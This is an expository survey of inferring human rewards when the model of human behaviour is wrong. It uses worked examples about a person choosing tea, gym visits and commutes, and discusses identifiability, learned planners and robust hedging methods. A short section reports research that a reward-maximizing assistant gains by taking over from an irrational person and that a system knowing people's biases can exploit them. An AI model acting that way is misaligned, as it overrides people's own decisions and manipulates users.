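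The three methods ranked differently in a test with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. A separate reward model supplied the simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts, again with a shifted curve. DPO got worse as before, but the regression method was now unstable, and the method with the logistic approximation was the most reliable. Kallus ran this test only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively. Because the preferences were simulated, the test also doesn't show how far real people's choices depart from the logistic curve.

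## Learning the human model from the same behavior

All the errors described so far came from assuming a particular model of the person. An obvious alternative is to learn both the model and the reward from the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without some further assumption about the person. They call the behavioral model a planner and look for pairs of a planner p and a reward function R that fit the observed policy π, so that p(R) = π.

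### Five explanations of a cup of tea

Suppose the office has only coffee and tea, and Ines takes tea every afternoon. Coffee is really worth 3 to her and tea 2, but habit adds 1.5 to the appeal of tea. All the pairs below predict her behavior perfectly.

| Explanation | How Ines chooses | Worth of coffee, tea | What an assistant brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | adds 1.5 to tea, then takes the best | 3, 2 | coffee |
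| Fixed habit | takes tea whatever the drinks are worth | 0, 0 | either |
| Perfect planner | takes the best | 0, 1 | tea |
| Perfect anti-planner | takes the worst | 0, −1 | coffee |
| The truth negated | reverses the signs, adds 1.5 to tea, takes the best | −3, −2 | tea |

The anti-planner explanation leads to the right drink only by luck. If Ines drank tea because she liked it better, the same explanation would fit her behavior, and the assistant would still bring her coffee.

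The same constructions work for any deterministic policy. A perfect planner fits the behavior if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else. An anti-planner, which seeks the lowest reward, fits if the signs of those rewards are reversed. A fixed habit ignores the reward, so it fits with every reward function, including zero, and behavior alone therefore can't rule any of them out.

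Watching Ines in several environments reduced the ambiguities described earlier, but more observation doesn't help here, because a fixed habit can specify what she does in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

They also apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an assistant does, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If each drink can be worth anything from −1 to 1, bringing the wrong one can lose 2. An assistant that tosses a coin to choose loses at most 1 on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

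### Why simplicity may not break the tie

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

They begin with the simplest pair that fits the behavior, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward gives the person's policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into a fixed habit with no reward. If K is the complexity of a pair, then

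K(fixed habit, no reward) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c,

where c is the length of the extra instructions. The same reasoning applies to the perfect planner and the anti-planner, so all three are among the simplest explanations.

Negating both the true planner and the true reward takes only a few more symbols, so the negated pair is about as simple as the true one.

Finally, they argue that the true pair is much more complex than the three degenerate ones. It has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so choosing one division into biases and preferences adds information that isn't in the behavior. Nobody has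 found a simple rule for making the division, despite centuries of trying.

The first two steps hold for any programming language in which the extra instructions are short. This condition matters because one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest possible description. The third step is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture.

The conjecture could be false even if human biases are very complex. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behavior works by running the true planner on the true reward. The fixed habit would then have to contain that program plus the extra instructions, so the true pair would be simpler. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the true pair were 10 bits shorter, it would be about 1,000 times as probable as the fixed habit. The disagreements about rationality don't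 exclude this possibility, since every pair contains information that the behavior doesn't. The failed searches show that the division is hard to find, but a short program might still describe it.

However, a program can predict behavior without marking which of its parts are preferences. If it had 1,000 parts and no simple rule for telling preferences from biases, labeling them could take up to 1,000 bits, far more than the fixed habit's extra instructions. Whether the true explanation is also the simplest therefore depends partly on how brains work. If they contain something like a separate reward and planner, labeling the preferences may take few extra bits.

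The problem of negation remains even then. In physics, nobody has to choose between two versions of a theory that differ only by minus signs that cancel, because both make the same predictions. Here the choice matters, because the minus signs reverse what an assistant tries to achieve. A prior that favors the version without minus signs by a few bits is weak protection against an assistant pursuing the opposite of what someone wants.

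Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, because a fixed habit runs about as fast as the behavior it copies. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as a fixed habit in some states and a perfect planner in the rest.

### Evidence from speech and from inside the head

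Ines could tell the observer that she prefers coffee and drinks tea out of habit. But speaking is also behavior, and saying this could itself be part of a fixed habit. To use her statement as evidence, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. That assumption is often reasonable, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their values.

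Looking at how someone reaches a decision can help more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She holds a full house, which loses only if he has four tens. She may call because she wants the money and judges her chances by the cards, or because she wants Bob to win, hoping to seduce him, and judges her chances by his confidence. The call is therefore consistent with two exactly opposite rewards.

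If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation is right. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it was below 50%. But the observer would have to know what each variable stands for, and a brain has no labeled variables. Brain data can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the same behavior, but only with an assumption about how brain activity relates to beliefs and preferences.

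Armstrong later proposed a way to build in more of these assumptions. As *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarizes it, the proposal starts from partial preferences, which are simple comparisons a person makes within a mental model of a situation. For example, Ines might imagine a sleepy afternoon and think that coffee would be better than tea. She might also have a preference about her preferences, such as not wanting habit to decide what she drinks. The method sorts these comparisons by level and combines them from the top down into a single utility function. Instead of choosing which planner to assume, researchers using this method have to decide which thoughts count as preferences and how much weight to give each.

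### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions an observer has to add "normative", because they concern what people value and what counts as rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People regularly infer each other's preferences and often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share such assumptions.

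The easiest assumption to add is that people are nearly rational. It excludes the anti-planner and the fixed habit, but in the tea example it favors the perfect planner, which leads to the wrong conclusion that Ines prefers tea.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* makes a weaker assumption. The observer specifies only how far from optimal each demonstrator may be, and keeps every reward consistent with that limit and the observed behavior. If Ines loses at most 1 per afternoon, coffee is worth at most 1 more than tea. This conclusion is correct, but it doesn't determine which drink she prefers.

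Another option is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known, as Reddy and colleagues did for false beliefs. Suppose Ines's employer pays her a bonus for using an unfamiliar printer, and the observer learns from her choices that habit is worth 1.5 to her. If she chooses drinks with Boltzmann noise and a β of 1, she takes coffee 38% of the time. The log-odds of coffee are about −0.5, and correcting for the habit gives −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, the true difference in reward between coffee and tea. This works only if habit affects her choice of drinks as strongly as her choice of printers.

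The planner also has to stay the same over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning how people fall short of optimal behavior assume a fixed policy, which excludes people who are still learning.

### A learned planner in simulated grids

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests the two main ways of choosing among the combinations of reward and bias that explain the same behavior. Both methods assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. One also assumes that the observer knows the reward in some of those environments, and the other also assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

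In both methods, the planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the repeated calculation of long-run values. It takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Its output changes smoothly with both its weights and the reward, so the same training procedure can adjust either one to fit the demonstrator's behavior.

With known rewards, the observer trains the network on 7,000 policies paired with their rewards, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain 1,000 other policies. Without known rewards, the observer first trains the network on 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent and uses the network to make a first guess at the rewards behind 8,000 real demonstrations. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

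The environments were random 14 by 14 grids with seven squares that gave positive or negative reward. The six kinds of simulated demonstrator were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, one that overestimated how likely its moves were to succeed, and one that underestimated it. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The score was the true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the published scores over the demonstrators in each group.

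| Observer's planner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned by assuming near-optimality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model with the same network. The clearest gain was for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning the planner from known rewards scored about 99% and assuming Boltzmann rationality scored 75–77%. For the other demonstrators, much of the advantage came from not having to know in advance whether the behavior was noisy.

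Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from using a neural network outweighed the gain from learning the bias. On the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. They report 86.2% in the text for the method without known rewards, but in their detailed results they list that figure for a variant and 88.5% for the method itself.

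This comparison measures how much worse an imperfect network does than an exact planner that has the right model. When the demonstrators were noisy, the exact planner had the wrong model and did far worse than the learned planners. The results therefore support exact planning only for an observer who already knows roughly how the demonstrator behaves.

The grids were also an easy test, since an exact planner that wrongly assumed optimality still scored 88–99% for the biased demonstrators without noise. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because finding the best square is enough to do well, and most of these demonstrators eventually reached it. The same biases could do more harm in a task where second-best options matter.

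One of their tests shows the problem of degenerate explanations in practice. When they skipped the initial training on optimal behavior and learned the planner and rewards together from scratch, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted behavior better than the one with initial training. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 64%. Choosing the version with the higher predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the nearly useless reward.

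### Skipping the planner

If the network's errors as a planner were the main obstacle, a method that doesn't need a planner should do better. One such method is the direct approach of *Supervised Reward Inference*, mentioned earlier, which learns from examples that pair behavior with known rewards. On the grids from Shah and colleagues' work, it scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator and always matched or beat the older method with known rewards. It used about 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards.

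The method also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks where the demonstrations were very indirect. In one, the demonstrator reached toward the place where an object should go but never picked anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Standard methods that assume competent demonstrations made no progress.

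With enough examples and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could have produced the observed behavior, weighted by their probability. The method therefore does not need a model of the person, but it still cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same behavior.

It also needs a lot of labeled data for difficult tasks. With misleading demonstrations of the pick-and-place task, policies closed 78% of the distance after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each, but only 2% after training on 80 tasks with 100 labels each. When the labels didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the robot could exploit.

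Learning about people poses a harder problem because the new person must behave like those in the training data. All the demonstrators here were simulated, and the simulator supplied their rewards. Researchers can give volunteers a known reward in a game, but they have no reward labels for what people want from their own lives. Creating these labels, for example by asking people after long reflection, requires the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable.

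### Better predictions of real people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) learns part of the planner from human data. It assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead and that this number depends on the situation. The method trains several policies that share one reward but differ in how far ahead they add it up, then learns how to mix them in each state.

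They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what people did in situations held back from training.

| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method with unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| Learned foresight | 65% | 72% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 69% | 79% |

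Direct imitation predicted best, so accuracy on this test is not evidence for any particular division between planner and reward. The other two methods learned similar rewards, with an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Rewards from repeated runs of the new method were only slightly more correlated with each other, at about 0.80 and 0.87, so the large improvement in prediction came mostly from the planner.

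The inferred reward was at least not a copy of the behavior, whereas it would be under the perfect-planner explanation. In the crossing task, it favored walking forward over waiting in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues compared, even though people waited more often in six of them. But two methods can infer the same wrong reward, particularly when both build on the same algorithm.

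### The risk of knowing people's biases

Correctly separating preferences from biases can also be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that maximizes a person's reward has a reason to take over whenever the person acts irrationally. Ines loses 1 unit of reward every afternoon by drinking tea, so an assistant that could turn her into a perfect maximizer of her own reward would gain by doing so. This counts as a harm in the framework only if her reward function assigns value to making her own decisions.

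A system with other aims could exploit the same knowledge. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modeled a recommendation system with different amounts of information about its users. They concluded that information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous than information about their values, because the system can then exploit people without giving them anything they want. They recommend learning values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behavior. This is difficult when behavior is the only evidence, because inferring values from behavior requires assumptions about the person's biases.

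## Hedging across several models of the person

An observer who can't tell which model of a person is right can keep several and look for an action that works acceptably under all of them. This requires a rule for weighing the models against each other, and the usual rules can lead to opposite choices from the same models and data.

### Two explanations of a skipped workout

In the gym example, Ines buys a membership 73% of the time and exercises 27% of the time once she has one. Two explanations fit this behavior exactly. She may plan consistently and like owning a membership but not exercising, in which case a workout is worth −1 to her, benefits included. Or she may be a naive hyperbolic planner who keeps putting exercise off, in which case a workout is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to her under a constant discount factor of 0.9.

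Once she is a member, an assistant can book her a session, which she would attend, or leave her alone, which is worth 0. Watching her for longer won't settle the choice, because both explanations predict the same behavior and their relative probability never changes. Suppose the observer gives the naive explanation a probability of 20%. The assistant could then follow one of these rules:

- Averaging weights each model by its posterior probability (its probability given the data) and picks the action with the highest expected reward.
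- A worst-case rule keeps every reward that some model allows. It picks the action with the highest minimum reward, or the one with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the reward lost compared with the best action.
- A tail-risk rule averages only over the worst outcomes, for example the worst half of the probability.
- A cheapest-failure rule commits to the single model that costs least if it is wrong.

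| Rule | Book a session | Leave her alone | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.2 × 11 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 | 0 | book |
| Minimum reward | −1 | 0 | leave her alone |
| Maximum regret | 1 | 11 | book |
| Average of the worst half | −1 | 0 | leave her alone |
| Average of the worst 90% | 0.33 | 0 | book |
| Cost if the assumed model is wrong | 1 | 11 | book |

Unlike regret, the minimum-reward rule depends on an arbitrary choice of where to set zero under each explanation. Behavior reveals only differences in reward, so one could equally give the booked session a value of 0 under both explanations. Leaving Ines alone would then be worth 1 or −11, and the rule would recommend booking. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) warn about this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* and compare every reward with a reference point, such as staying in the starting state.

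Averaging and the regret rule depend on the models sharing a common scale. Both values in the example assume a β of 1. If the observer thought that a consistent Ines would choose much more noisily, with a β of 0.05, the same 27% would imply that a workout is worth −20 to her. Averaging would then give −13.8 for the session, and both rules would switch to leaving her alone. An error of scale that is harmless under one model can therefore reverse the decision when the observer combines several.

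### When every model on the list is wrong

Averaging protects the observer only while several candidates remain plausible. As data accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on the candidate that predicts best, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence from the person's actual behavior, even if no candidate is true. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) traces this result to Berk in 1966, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves it for models that need infinitely many parameters. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), the main conditions for a finite list are that one candidate is strictly closest to the truth and that every candidate starts with nonzero probability.

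The model that best predicts a person's choices can have the wrong reward. As before, coffee is worth 1 more than tea to Ines, but habit adds 1.5 to the appeal of tea, so with a β of 1 she takes coffee 38% of the time. The observer considers two strengths of habit, 0 and 3, which are equally far from the true value of 1.5.

| Candidate | Predicted share of coffee | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No habit, coffee better by 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
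| No habit, tea better by 1 | 27% | 0.03 |
| Habit of 3, coffee better by 1 | 12% | 0.22 |
| Habit of 3, tea better by 1 | 2% | 0.87 |

The third candidate has the right reward and the right kind of bias, but the second fits Ines's choices better. If the two start out equally likely and she takes coffee at her usual rate, the odds against the third are 2.6 to 1 after 5 afternoons, 46 to 1 after 20 and about 200 million to 1 after 100. An assistant that averages over the list will soon bring tea without hesitation. Adding the true habit of 1.5 to the list would not be enough if the list also allowed tea to be better by 0.5 with no habit, since both explanations would fit her choices equally well.

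In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, knowing only the type of a bias often helped the observer, but the researchers told the observer which type it was. An observer who has to pick the type by how well it predicts behavior can pick the wrong one, as in the example.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove more generally that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring rewards. Their example has two possible rewards and three actions. The first action occurs only under the first reward and the last only under the second, so only the middle action is ambiguous. In nine observations, the middle action occurs once under the first reward and twice under the second. One model makes the observed actions four times as probable as the other does, but treats the middle action as equally likely under both rewards. The worse predictor correctly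 treats it as a sign of the second reward. It gives the true rewards behind the nine actions a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the better predictor. (Milli and Dragan print an expression equal to 0.099, which would contradict their claim, but their own tables give 0.148.)

An assistant's actions can also affect which model it ends up favoring. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, the closest model depends on how often the learner has taken each action. An assistant that always brings Ines tea collects different evidence from one that lets her choose.

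### Is the person teaching or just acting?

Milli and Dragan also study whether it is safer to assume that a person is literal and only pursues the reward, or pedagogic and chooses actions to teach a robot what the reward is.

For example, a robot watches someone to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it can. Suppose the robot considers both rules equally likely and then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 67%. If it assumes a pedagogic person, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is a mistake if the person was just walking and not trying to teach.

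They prove that the second kind of mistake leads to a lower payoff. Write U(H, R) for the payoff that the person and the robot share, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one at teaching a literal robot.

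This supports the literal robot under a worst-case rule, but not necessarily under the other rules. Suppose the literal robot's payoff is 5 with a teacher and 4 with a literal person, while the pedagogic robot's payoffs are 10 and 3. The literal robot has the better worst case, 4 rather than 3. But taking a teacher literally loses 5 compared with the right assumption, while mistaking a literal person for a teacher loses only 1. If both kinds of people are equally common, the pedagogic robot averages 6.5 and the literal robot 4.5.

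Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people gave demonstrations in a grid. The grid had three colors of tile, each either safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group knew that another person would learn from their demonstrations. Assuming that people were teaching when they were just doing the task led to significantly worse inferences than the opposite mistake. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better, but not significantly so.

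Part of the reason is that people differ. The literal model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the pedagogic model did. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also depart from the pedagogic model in other ways.

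### Direct tests with several human models

Milli and Dragan tested a model that mixes literal and pedagogic behavior at each step. It fit people who were trying to teach far better than either pure model did, but the robot did not infer rewards more accurately when it used the mixed model.

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, found a benefit to hedging in simulation. A person points to one short screw, and the robot has to infer the length limit below which the person considers a screw short. Some people tend to choose a screw close to the limit, which reveals a lot about it, while others choose any short screw. The robot could assume one strategy, average over both with fixed weights, or update its beliefs about the strategy and the limit together.

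Over 100,000 simulated users, the joint update led to the fewest sorting errors when both strategies were equally common. In another test, 90% of users pointed near the limit, but the robot initially assigned both strategies equal probability. Averaging with fixed weights then did worse than assuming the common strategy, but the joint update did better over time. In these tests, the true strategy was always one of those the robot considered.

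Evans and colleagues' program also hedges in this way, by inferring a person's tastes and planner type together. Direct comparisons between hedging over human models and committing to one are rare, and the two described here have conflicting results. The comparison that used real people showed no benefit from hedging. Skalse and Abate note that little research has addressed even the simpler question of how sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to a wrong model.

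### Hedging over rewards under a single model

Much better developed are methods that assume one model of the person and hedge only over the rewards that remain possible under it. Inverse reward design is an example. Instead of watching behavior, the robot receives a reward function that an engineer wrote for a training environment, and treats it as evidence about what the engineer wants. The model is

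P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training),

where a robot that follows the written reward does the earning. Any true reward that would have led to similar behavior in training remains plausible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested hedging over reward functions in grid worlds. The training environment had only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test environment was lava. A robot that optimized the written reward as given could walk through the lava. Training had provided no information about lava, so the hedging robot, which planned for the worst of its sampled reward functions, mostly avoided it. Choosing the worst case separately at each step worked better than choosing one bad reward function for the whole path. Both robots did worse when they had to identify the terrain with an error-prone classifier.

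Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer a compromise between the average and the worst case. Let X be a policy's expected return under a reward drawn from the posterior. Their method, BROIL, maximizes

λ · E[X] + (1 − λ) · CVaR(X),

where CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average of X over the worst 1 − α of the probability. It equals the largest value over z of z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / (1 − α). In the gym example with α = 0.5, BROIL books the session if λ is above 0.42.

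The first test used a factory machine with four stages of wear and uncertain repair costs. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts, because waiting was cheaper on average. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two before. At intermediate values of λ, giving up a little average return greatly reduced the tail risk.

In their other test, a demonstrator crossed a grid using only white cells, leaving it unclear how bad red cells were. Planning with the average reward led to a shortcut through red. With λ = 0, BROIL avoided red entirely when it measured risk by regret relative to the demonstrator, but still crossed one red cell when it measured risk by reward. Both versions outperformed an average-case and a worst-case method. But Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on rewards drawn from the observer's posterior, which assumed Boltzmann rationality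 with a β of 10, so the test can't show whether the hedge helps when that assumption is wrong.

Language-model training uses similar hedges, usually over an ensemble of reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward of the form −η log E[exp(−r/η)], where η is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. This reward is close to the average when η is large and close to the worst case when η is small. For the gym session, it is 0.51 with η = 10 and −0.78 with η = 1. However, if all the reward models learn from the same answers under the Bradley-Terry formula, they share its errors, so all of them would learn to leave out the Pell Grant information.

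### Averaging over everything one model allows

Reward centroids are averages over all the rewards that fit the behavior, within certain limits. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that planning with the centroid minimizes the average loss over these rewards. They also show that the usual starting assumption, that all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely, favors some policies over others. They correct this by limiting long-run values instead of rewards. The centroids then have simple formulas, apart from scale and an added constant:

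| Assumed model | Reward for an action |
|---|---|
| Optimality | 1 if the person takes it, 0 if not |
| Maximal causal entropy | log π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann rationality | log of π(a given s) divided by the highest action probability in s |

For Ines's commute, the two noisy models rate the bicycle 1 higher than the bus. If the bus company eliminates all delays, the bus becomes the better choice (9 against 8.2), but planning with either centroid still leads to cycling. In simulated grids where the arrow keys worked in reverse, policies based on centroids likewise tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions.

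The formulas also show why adding models does not always improve the hedge. If Ines takes tea 62% of the time out of habit, both noisy centroids favor tea by 0.5. Averaging them would give no protection, because neither model allows for habit.

### Replacing the list with a bound on mistakes

An observer can also avoid listing models by only bounding how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, as described earlier. This covers every bias that causes a shortfall no larger than the bound.

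*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* tests this in 20 by 20 grids with 20 shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last. In the other, each knew a single shortcut that the others didn't. The comparison method assumed maximum-entropy behavior. The score is how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy when both are evaluated with the inferred reward, so lower is better.

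| Demonstrators | Bounds, 1 → 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 → 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 → 0.002 | 0.594 → 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | 0.389 → 0.043 | 0.564 → 0.550 |

In the second test, no demonstrator was close to optimal, but together they covered all the shortcuts. The maximum-entropy method kept favoring the routes that most of them took by mistake. A constant reward would also score a perfect 0, so the score alone doesn't prove the inferred rewards are useful. A test with a small language model avoids this problem. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and the learned model had to score a correct answer above a nearly correct one. It succeeded 70% of the time with bounds and 32% with maximum entropy, while a constant reward would score 50%.

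The observer has to set the bound on the person's loss correctly. If Ines is the naive planner, she loses about 8 per visit by skipping 73% of workouts. If she is consistent, she loses only 0.27 by exercising 27% of the time. An observer who assumes that she loses at most 2 therefore rules out the naive explanation, even if it is true, while one who allows a loss of 10 still has to choose between the two explanations. In the experiments, such choices are made by picking the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor baseline policy, not by planning for the worst case.

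Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do plan for the worst case. Their rule chooses the action or policy x that minimizes

max L(r, x), over all rewards r that fit the feedback,

where L(r, x) is the loss from x if r is the true reward. They treat all the feedback as correct, so each piece narrows the set of rewards. An observer who is unsure which human model is right has to do the opposite and keep every reward that at least one model allows. The same formula then works as a hedge over models. For the gym, with regret as the loss, the best choice is to book the session with probability 11/12, which limits the expected regret to 0.92.

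If this minimum is too high, hedging is not enough, because no choice is safe in the worst case. The observer then has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

### The price of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids unfamiliar lava. They suggest that the robot use its remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the engineer. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway.

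Hedging also takes more computation. Brown and colleagues can find a BROIL policy for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, but they first need samples from the posterior, which usually requires solving a planning problem many times. With several human models, the observer would have to repeat the sampling for each. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous environments by scoring each trial run under every candidate reward, which takes more computation but no extra trials. Worst-case planning over all the rewards that fit the behavior is generally hard to compute.

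The list of candidate models affects each rule differently. Suppose the observer in the gym example adds a third explanation, with a probability of 1%, in which Ines has a hidden injury and a workout is worth −50. The average value of the session falls from 1.4 to about 0.9, so averaging still recommends booking it. But the largest possible regret from booking rises from 1 to 50, so the regret rule now recommends leaving her alone. If the injury is real but the observer leaves it off the list, neither rule accounts for it. And if the list includes a fixed habit, which fits any behavior with any reward, watching her doesn't change what the worst-case rules recommend.
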